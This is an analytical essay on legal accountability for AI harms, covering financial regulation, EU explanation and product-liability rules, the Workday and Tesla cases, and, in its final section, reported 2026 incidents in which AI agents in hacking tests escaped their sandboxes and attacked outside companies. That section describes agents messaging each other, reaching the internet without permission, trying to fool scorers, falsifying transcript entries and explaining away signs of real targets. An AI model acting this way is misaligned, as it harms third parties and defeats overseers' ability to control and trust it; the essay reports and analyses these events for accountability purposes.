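The case of Carlos Abarca shows how this works when a supplier is involved. He was chief information officer of TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. The move left many customers unable to use their accounts properly for weeks. A separate company had built and run the platform. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), fined Abarca £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the supplier was ready. The regulator didn't need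 to show that he could have predicted the particular faults.

AI agents will make such cases harder. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance, published in 2026, warns that the regulator may be unable to identify who is responsible for an AI system's decisions, or that managers may be unable to exercise "meaningful human control" over them. Reed and colleagues quote this warning and note that the review leaves the question to a future reform of liability. Earlier FCA documents suggested that the regulator would probably not accept an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

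The regime can probably survive if regulators judge managers on the decisions they still make. Suppose a bank uses an agent to approve loans. The responsible manager can't predict each decision, but she decides which loans the agent may approve, what tests it must pass and who can switch it off. The regulator can ask whether those were reasonable steps, as it did at TSB. She is in a better position than the recruiter in the hiring example, because she can refuse to use the agent.

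It would be unfair to hold her responsible if the supplier hid a known fault, or if no reasonable test would have found the fault. In those cases, a rule that always holds somebody inside the bank responsible would leave that person taking the blame for a failure they could not reasonably have prevented. The regulator would need to look further up the supply chain.

### From checking afterwards to watching live

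One of the two ways Reed and colleagues want regulators to reach suppliers is through customers' contracts. The FCA already requires financial firms that outsource work to ensure that the supplier discloses important developments, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. A bank's regulator can therefore obtain records that customers of a small hiring vendor could only request.

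The other way is to regulate the suppliers directly. Since 2025 the UK Treasury has been able to designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system. Such a company must assess itself every year, rehearse for incidents and undergo an annual review by a regulator. Reed and colleagues expected the first designations of major AI providers by the end of 2026. But the regime is meant to prevent the financial system from collapsing, so it would do little for a customer whose bank wrongly refuses them a loan. Foreign governments may also object to British rules for their companies.

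Reed and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is to give supervisors live access to logs, test results and documentation, with clear routes for raising an alarm and possibly the authority to suspend a system. At present a firm investigates its own failures after the fact and reports to the regulator. Reed and colleagues think this won't work for agents, because their past mistakes are hard to explain and may not recur in the same form. No team of humans could read all the live records, so supervisors would need AI as well, which the Mills Review also recommends.

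Live supervision could reveal problems that no single firm can see. Suppose twenty lenders use the same model, each gets 400 applications a month from people with a gap in employment, and each normally approves half. The developer updates the model, and the approval rate falls to 47%. Each lender now approves about 188 instead of 200, a drop that could easily be chance because the standard deviation is 10. A supervisor who combined the figures would see 3,760 approvals instead of 4,000. The standard deviation of the total is only about 45, so chance would almost never produce a drop of 240.

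A supervisor also needs a standard for judging what it sees. Reed and colleagues suggest that an AI system should do at least as well as a human would in the same situation. This is a workable starting point, but human recruiters have long marked down carers, and a tool that matched them would apply the same prejudice to every application. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act sets a better standard by comparing self-driving cars with "careful and competent" drivers.

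I would be cautious about one further suggestion in the paper.

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, argue that regulators may lack the expertise to spot system-wide risks, and that the law might require the major AI providers to do the analysis instead. Providers should supply the data and explain it, but if they also decide what counts as a risk, the regulator is again relying on companies' accounts of themselves.

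Live monitoring also raises the question of the regulator's own responsibility. If the regulator saw the twenty lenders' figures in March and did nothing until June, the lenders would say that it had tolerated the problem. The law would need to state that a regulator's silence does not count as approval.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026 by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, proposes a federal law for frontier developers. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

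The plan would require developers to do much of what they now do voluntarily. The biggest change is the power to block training. The AI Office can take a model off the market and the Commerce Department can restrict who gets it, but a model can cause harm inside the company before either acts.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of its regulation and uses it for its own benefit, often to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford a large compliance department while a new competitor might not, and a company that helps write the rules can shape them around what it already does.

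Sacks's charge doesn't show that the rules would be bad. A power to block training would affect Anthropic before almost anyone else, because few companies train models at that level. The risk of capture depends more on details such as who decides that a model is "much stronger" and who appoints the evaluators. If the duties applied only above a high threshold, and officials with no stake in the companies set that threshold and published their reasons, small competitors would have little to fear. Leaving the rules voluntary gives the companies even more control over them.

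### Who checks the regulator?

In Bovens's terms, a regulator is a forum for the companies it supervises, but it should also be an actor that answers to somebody else.

Courts are the obvious place to challenge a regulator that does too much. A developer that the Commission fines under the AI Act can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. American courts can normally set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from that kind of review. A company in Anthropic's position in June would have had to rely on narrower arguments, for example that the decision was unconstitutional. Voluntary agreements are even harder to challenge, because there may be no formal decision for a court to examine.

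Courts are much less useful when a regulator does too little. A developer with a billion euros at stake will hire lawyers, but a rejected carer can rarely force an agency to open an investigation. Legislatures are better placed to ask why a regulator did not act. The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, for example, has pressed for stress tests of how the financial system would cope with an AI failure. Legislatures also control budgets, so EU politicians who want the AI Office to act faster can start by approving its 38 extra posts.

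An independent auditor can give a legislature the facts it needs to ask good questions, as New York State's comptroller did by re-checking how New York City enforced its hiring law.

Published reasons help courts and legislatures. Other managers can learn from the notice explaining Abarca's fine what the regulator expected of him, and critics can argue that it expected too much or too little. A regulator should also publish its reasons, with trade secrets removed, when it closes a serious case without acting. Otherwise nobody outside can tell whether it found nothing wrong, ran out of staff or gave in to pressure. The AI Office may well face such pressure. Soares reports that after Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

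## What can an affected person find out, contest and recover?

A regulator can fine the companies behind the hiring tool without getting the rejected applicant an interview. She has a rejection email and may not know that software scored her. She has to find out what happened before she can ask anyone to reconsider the decision or compensate her. EU law helps her with each of these steps, but several AI-specific rights don't yet cover hiring tools, and the new compensation rules exclude her kind of loss.

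### Finding out

From December 2027, the AI Act will require the retailer to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. The retailer's other duties on hiring tools under the Act start then too. Until then, the applicant depends mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It lets her ask the retailer for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, including any score. If the decision was purely automated, the retailer must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

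Companies and their customers have long disagreed about how much information that is. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman in Vienna, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. In October 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. The city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing more. CK went back to court, and the case eventually reached the Court of Justice.

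In February 2025 the EU court sided largely with CK. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, and a formula she can't follow isn't enough. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides what she may see.

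The court also suggested that a company could explain how much different data would have changed the result. The retailer could tell the applicant that she scored 46, needed 50, and would have scored 52 without the missing year. She would then know why she failed. But CK waited more than five years after her first court victory for this ruling, and few job applicants would wait that long.

The retailer might reply that its recruiter made the decision, so it was not purely automated. An earlier ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA weakens that defence. The court treated a score as an automated decision in itself if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A recruiter who spends four seconds on a CV probably draws strongly on the score.

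Article 86 of the AI Act should make that argument unnecessary. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right to an explanation covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, whether or not a person approves them. The decision must affect her significantly, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the retailer to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision.

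An article from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc argues that this right may add little because it remains secondary to the GDPR's. In hiring, it could add quite a lot, since recruiters usually make the final decision. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations should be good enough for people to challenge a decision. Even a good explanation concerns only one person. The applicant could learn that her missing year lowered her score by six points without learning whether the tool does the same to every carer.

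It is slightly unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a lawyer could argue that it has applied since August 2026. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments also postponed the rules that define them. Until December 2027, the retailer would therefore have a good argument that Article 86 does not yet cover its system.

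Impact assessments could reveal more about the pattern. The GDPR already requires one before a company uses automated scoring for decisions with serious effects, but the retailer writes it and doesn't have to publish it. The AI Act also requires public bodies, providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers to assess effects on fundamental rights, but this requirement doesn't cover an ordinary retailer.

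| What the applicant might use | What it gives her | When |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR access request | Her data, and the logic of an automated decision | Now |
| GDPR right to contest | Review by a person, and a chance to put her case | Now, for purely automated decisions |
| GDPR impact assessment | Nothing directly, though the authority can demand it | Now |
| AI Act notice | The knowledge that a high-risk system is involved | December 2027 |
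| AI Act explanation | The tool's role and the main elements of the decision | December 2027 in practice |
| AI Act complaint | A report to the market surveillance authority | Now, but most duties on hiring tools start in December 2027 |

The law firm Cooley gives a later date, August 2030, for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. The later date mainly benefits authorities with older systems, and people can't avoid these authorities' decisions by going elsewhere.

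### When nobody will reconsider

Under the GDPR, a person who contests an automated decision can demand human intervention and give her point of view. The regulation doesn't specify who must do the review, so a retailer that rejected a job applicant could give it to the recruiter who approved the rejection.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how badly a system of review can fail. Between about 2005 and 2019, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. One part of the scandal was a model that the authority used from 2013 to score applications. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that they had no information about why those applications had scored highly.

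If a parent made an administrative mistake or failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes.

Parents could object to the authority and then appeal to a court, but the authority left many objections unanswered for long periods. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised its treatment of 232 families and called for compensation. One of the authority's own legal advisers reached a similar conclusion, but managers didn't act on her advice. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed the authority, ministers, parliament and the courts in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the government resigned a month later.

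The model was only part of the problem, since people made the repayment rule and applied it to many parents whom no algorithm had selected. But the model flagged people as suspects without giving reasons, later officials and judges relied on what others had already decided, and nobody had to look at the family's case afresh. For the hiring tool, a useful reviewer would be someone who hasn't seen the score, has time to read the CV, and can put the applicant back on the shortlist.

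### Complaints and group claims

If the retailer refuses, the applicant can complain to the data protection authority, which must investigate as far as appropriate and tell her the outcome. She can go to court if it does nothing for three months. Article 85 of the AI Act also lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Decoded*. That authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't entitle her to a decision on her case. For now she could complain about a forbidden practice, such as using a tool that reads candidates' emotions from video, but not about a breach of the duties for high-risk systems, because those duties don't apply yet.

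Acting together would help, because one rejection is weak evidence of how a tool treats carers in general. The GDPR lets a non-profit organisation bring a complaint or a claim on people's behalf. A 2020 EU directive also lets approved organisations sue over breaches of listed laws, including the AI Act. However, the directive protects consumers, and a job applicant may not count as one. A borrower rejected by a credit-scoring tool would have a stronger case under it.

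### A product law that doesn't cover lost jobs

The biggest recent change in compensation law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, add that this covers software that runs in the cloud and that AI providers count as manufacturers. The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules.

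The rejected applicant will probably get nothing under the Directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless the property is used exclusively for work, and loss of data unless the data is used even partly for work. According to its recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. If the rejection led to diagnosed depression, she could try to claim for that, but she would have to show that the tool lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court may doubt that safety includes fair scoring.

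The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made carelessness easier to prove in claims about AI under national law, possibly including discrimination claims like hers. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it was withdrawing the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Other claims about AI therefore remain mostly a matter for each country's law, as Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* notes.

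### A patient and a late alarm

The Product Liability Directive would be much more useful to a patient in the hospital Schnurr described, where one vendor's recalibrated risk scores made another vendor's ward alarm slower to call a nurse. Suppose the new rules cover the alarm, and a patient suffers brain damage during the delay and sues the alarm's manufacturer.

She first needs enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as nursing notes that show when she deteriorated and when the alarm sounded. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The manufacturer may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in a form she can understand. The court can restrict who sees trade secrets.

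She still has to prove that the alarm was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but the court will presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence it should.
- The alarm breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The recitals include a failure to build in legally required logging.
- The alarm obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

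Once she has established a defect, the court will presume that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury. In complicated cases, if she has excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link despite the disclosure, she only has to show that the defect or link is likely. According to the recitals, she doesn't have to explain how the AI works to show this difficulty.

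That could decide the case. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that a prompt alarm would have prevented the brain damage. A court that demands a high degree of probability would normally reject her claim, but it might accept 60% as "likely", a word the Directive doesn't define. The manufacturer could still try to rebut the presumption.

An affected person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to hold liable. The manufacturer may lawfully delete its logs long before that period ends, and the disclosure rule would then not help, because it covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal".

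### Modifiers and shared liability

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. The new Directive removes this defence for software and updates under the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still send updates counts as having control of the product. The change suits AI well because vendors often keep changing their systems for years.

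The alarm's manufacturer can also argue that it didn't consent to the hospital connecting the risk scores to the alarm, since under the recitals a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible. However, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the alarm. If hospitals commonly feed risk scores into it, an alarm that fails when the scores change may be defective in itself. The vendor of the risk scores is harder to sue, because its update made the scores more accurate.

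Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. The Directive uses product safety law's definition of a substantial modification where that law has one, so the AI Act's definition will probably matter too. Under Article 25 of the Act, according to the AI Act Service Desk, the first provider is no longer the provider of the modified system. Under the Directive, however, the original manufacturer can remain liable for a defect that was there from the start. The modifier isn't liable if it proves that the defect is in a part it didn't affect.

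Continuous learning can also count as a substantial modification. Under the recitals, a substantially modified product counts as newly on the market, so an AI system sold in 2025 could come under the new Directive if it later changes enough.

The Directive also provides for joint and several liability. Suppose the patient loses €3 million and a court holds both the alarm's manufacturer and the supplier of a defective model inside it liable. If the manufacturer is bankrupt, she can claim the full €3 million from the supplier. A liability cap in the supplier's contract with the manufacturer wouldn't reduce her claim, because contracts can't limit what companies owe the injured person. The companies would still owe her the full amount if a nurse's carelessness contributed to the injury.

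Under the Directive, a manufacturer isn't liable for a defect if it proves that nobody could have discovered it with the most advanced knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. AI developers may try to use this defence for unexpected behaviour. The recitals make that harder, because under them a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop such behaviour should remain liable for the harm. Countries can restrict the defence, and Finland excludes it.

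How soon patients can use these rules depends on where they live, because each member state has to write them into its own law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported, with less than four months to go, that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve states had drafts, and five had made no known progress. A patient generally can't rely on a directive against a private company, so if her country is late, she may have to wait or sue the state for the delay.

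### Suing the maker of a hiring tool

The rejected applicant's best claim in Europe is probably for sex discrimination. Women take most of the career breaks for caregiving, so a penalty for a missing year may be indirect discrimination, which means a neutral-looking rule that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. She doesn't need to show that anyone intended this. If she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the retailer has to prove there was none, for example by justifying the rule.

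Those facts are hard to get. A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a software developer. In her case, the EU court held in 2012 that a rejected applicant has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything can count against it. The applicant can therefore use the retailer's silence as evidence, though it is much weaker evidence than the tool's results for a thousand other people.

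In the United States, a similar claim has got further. Derek Mobley says employers using screening tools from Workday, a large human resources software vendor, rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday rather than the employers. In 2024 the federal court in Northern California let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had handed part of their hiring to its software. The law firm Seyfarth, in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), attributes this partly to the court's wish to avoid a loophole in liability. Otherwise, an employer could blame the software, and the vendor could reply that it employs none of the applicants.

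In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explains that other applicants could then learn of the lawsuit and join. HR Dive (2026) reported that in March 2026 Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from rules that are neutral on paper but harm older people.

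In June 2026, a court rejected Workday's argument that it couldn't be liable under California law if the employer itself wasn't. The court held that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. The plaintiffs' allegation that the screening decisions came from Workday's operations in California was enough at this stage to let applicants from other states use California law too.

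The same ruling allowed a disability claim very similar to the carer's complaint. One plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that the tools may treat employment gaps and patterns of medical leave as signs of poor health. The court did not decide whether they do. Workday denies the allegations and told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or identify protected characteristics. Even if true, that would not answer the whole claim, because a tool can penalise a gap without identifying the illness behind it.

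No court has yet ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate, and Workday will be able to present evidence against treating the applicants as a group. The agency argument is also weaker against companies further back in the supply chain, such as the developer of a general-purpose model. The hiring vendor performs a task the retailer would otherwise do itself, while the developer only supplies something the vendor uses.

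### One third of the fault

A jury has already divided the blame in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for his phone and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

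In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the amounts that Tesla has to pay, and dividing the compensation by 0.33 gives the full losses:

| | Full losses | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides' estate | about $59.1 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70.0 million | $23.1 million |
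| Compensation in total | about $129.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | | $242.6 million |

The other 67% of the compensation, about $86.5 million, was McGee's share. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla doesn't have to cover what McGee can't pay. Under the EU's new Directive, a manufacturer liable for a defective car would owe the victims full compensation even if the driver was also at fault. But most of what Tesla owes is punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, and the Directive doesn't provide for them.

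Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, business groups argued in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the jury had punished Tesla for leaving out features that were not standard in 2019. These were a block on using Autopilot in unsuitable places, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They also argued that McGee had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator, and that no car at the time would have prevented the crash.

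The objection is strongest for the automatic braking, which could make a car brake for hazards that aren't there. It is weaker for the other two features because drivers' tendency to stop paying attention was well known by 2019, as Uber's crash in Tempe had shown the year before. A company can also be careless even if its competitors are too. The jury avoided the outcome in Tempe, where nearly all the legal blame fell on the person in the driving seat.

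The size of the punitive award is easier to attack, since it is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share would be $127.8 million, which would bring Tesla's total to about $170 million. The Chamber's case page lists the appeal as pending, and there appears to be no ruling yet.

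### Fault or strict liability?

The Florida jury weighed each party's fault, while the EU's Directive makes a manufacturer pay for a defect even without proof that it was careless. Lawmakers who want to cover the rest of the AI supply chain have to choose between these approaches or combine them.

Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor tie accountability to knowledge and control, and defend a version of fault-based responsibility in *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025). Reed and colleagues cite them to support dividing responsibility by what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. For the hiring tool, a court would ask whether the developer knew that its model marked down people with a missing year, whether the vendor tested for this before doubling the weight of the rating, and whether the retailer checked who had disappeared from its shortlists. This is fair to the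 companies and gives each a reason to be careful about the part it controls.

The applicant would have to prove all this about companies whose records she has never seen. She might also find that every company took reasonable care and the combination still harmed her. She would then bear the loss, although she had less knowledge and control than any of them.

A standard way to judge carelessness is to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the tool has a defect that would cost applicants $2 million, which makes the expected loss $100,000. If a test that would find the defect costs $20,000, a vendor that skips it is careless and must pay for any resulting loss. If the test costs $150,000, skipping it is reasonable, and under a fault rule the applicants bear any loss.

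Strict liability would make the vendor pay in both cases. It wouldn't make the expensive test worthwhile, so it wouldn't prevent the harm, but it would move the cost from people who had no say to a company that can insure against it. The vendor could cover the expected loss by charging each of its 400 customers $250 more. Applicants also wouldn't have to argue about what the vendor should have known.

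Business groups object that strict liability turns manufacturers into insurers and discourages useful inventions. The Chamber similarly argues in its brief that Tesla's safety technology exposed the company to claims for not adding more. The risk is real, especially for a small vendor that can't get insurance. But victims usually still have to prove a defect, which can reopen much of the dispute over whether the manufacturer was careless. Under one of Florida's tests, for example, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

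A better arrangement would make the companies strictly liable to the injured person and divide the compensation among them by fault. The patient could recover everything from whichever liable company she could find. The companies, which have the records and lawyers for such a dispute, would then divide the amount according to what each had known and controlled. The EU's Directive already allows something like this for physical injury, although it leaves the division to national law. Discrimination law comes fairly close for the rejected applicant, because she can claim against the retailer without proving that anyone was careless. How much the retailer can then recover from the vendor, and the vendor from the developer, depends mostly on their contracts.

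## Who answered when AI agents broke into outside companies in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into outside companies' computer systems. Far fewer parties could be held responsible than when the hiring tool rejects an applicant and the developer, the vendor and the retailer can each blame another company. The company that had trained the model was usually also running it, in a test that involved no customers.

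Developers test how well a model can hack before they decide how to release it. They give it a practice target and a piece of hidden information to find, and they switch off the safeguards that customers get, to measure the most the model can do. The model should not be able to attack real systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had escaped such a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed three break-ins on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. The table covers OpenAI and Anthropic, which both published long reports.

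| | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's four cases |
|---|---|---|
| Who built the model? | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who ran it? | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who set up the test? | OpenAI | Irregular, a testing firm, built the environment; Anthropic wrote the instructions |
| Who was harmed? | Hugging Face, some of its users, and account holders at other services | Several outside organisations, including a security company |
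| Who noticed? | Hugging Face | Anthropic, when it reviewed old tests |
| How long did disclosure take? | Eight days from the end of the attack | Up to about four months for three cases, about eight for the fourth |
| Who investigated? | Both companies, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research, state attorneys general | Anthropic and Irregular; METR under an agreement |
| What followed? | OpenAI shut the main model down; subpoenas; a lawsuit by California; questions from the EU | Anthropic halted its hacking tests and tightened its controls; questions from the EU |

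### Three warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI says its staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack. In late May one team noticed AI agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline and closed the route they knew about, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The next day agents found another way onto the internet.

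OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". That is a fair excuse for how it handled the May warning, but a weak one for July, when it restarted its tests two days after discovering that the test agents could take over part of its own infrastructure. It reports that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating, although one of its teams had seen them communicating in May.

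This is the problem of many hands inside a single company, so Hugging Face doesn't need to know which employee was at fault. The case also resembles the one Königs imagined, in which an engineer designs, builds and operates a vehicle whose behavior she can't predict. Unlike that engineer, OpenAI took precautions. But it could foresee that capable hacking models with their safeguards off might hack something, even if nobody could have guessed the target would be Hugging Face.

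Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, but the company didn't know whose system it was. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI found out, according to The Decoder. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

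OpenAI linked the agents to the attack on 20 July, after an alert the day before. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face also found an OpenAI server name during its investigation, so identifying the attacker took records from both companies.

### What outsiders could check

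The best outside evidence comes from METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI, for which they took no payment. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their reasoning showed that they joined despite recognising the activity as out of bounds.

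The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents broke in. In July OpenAI said that its models had been trying to get the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many agents had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, and a stolen answer would have been of little use if the scorer also checked how they got it. If they are right, better protection of the answers would not have removed the agents' reason for breaking in.

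Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, all on a small scale. An investigator who relied only on the agents' own transcripts could have been misled, which is a practical reason to keep a second record outside the agent's software, as Zhao recommends.

The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators say they flagged any important redactions. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the account of the three warnings, which matters most for deciding whether the company was careless.

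Hugging Face, the victim, established some of the damage independently. It counted more than 17,600 hacking actions over about two and a half days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face also found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI's statement that the incident had no impact on customer data concerns only OpenAI's own customers.

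### Anthropic changes its explanation

Nobody outside Anthropic had connected its models with the break-ins. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, found three cases within a day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

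| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Explained them away |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
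| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Misread them for most of the run, then stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet examined this in depth |

In July Anthropic called the cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developer intends. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access anyway. On that account, the models made an understandable mistake.

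Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions one at a time, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of these results came from real systems. During the break-in, the original model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its steps.

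The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding clues that it was on the real internet. The clues raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. It held back in every replay only when it was told explicitly that the system was live on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and its actions reckless.

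Anthropic ran these experiments itself, and AI graders classified many of the results. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the Mythos 5 transcript and a conclusion that makes the company look worse. It has also given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December, so outsiders have confirmed much less about Anthropic's cases than about OpenAI's.

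### Who answers for a misconfigured test?

Irregular built an environment with an open connection, and Anthropic didn't check it. Anthropic also told the models something false about their surroundings and set no limits on where they could search. It blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies. It also promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a good attitude for engineers but not an admission of legal liability.

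A court could reasonably give Irregular part of the blame. Anthropic believes that none of the break-ins would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But a cautious model would have stopped at the first good evidence that it was attacking an outside company, and Anthropic was responsible for the model. An open connection is an ordinary mistake that any company running such tests should expect sooner or later.

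The model's behaviour can also be traced partly to a human decision. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without. Staff found the version without the exercises more usable, and Anthropic released it although its test results were slightly worse. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The choice may have been reasonable given the evidence at the time, since the difference in test results was within the normal variation between training runs. Still, the company can explain who chose what and why, which one would not expect if there were a responsibility gap.

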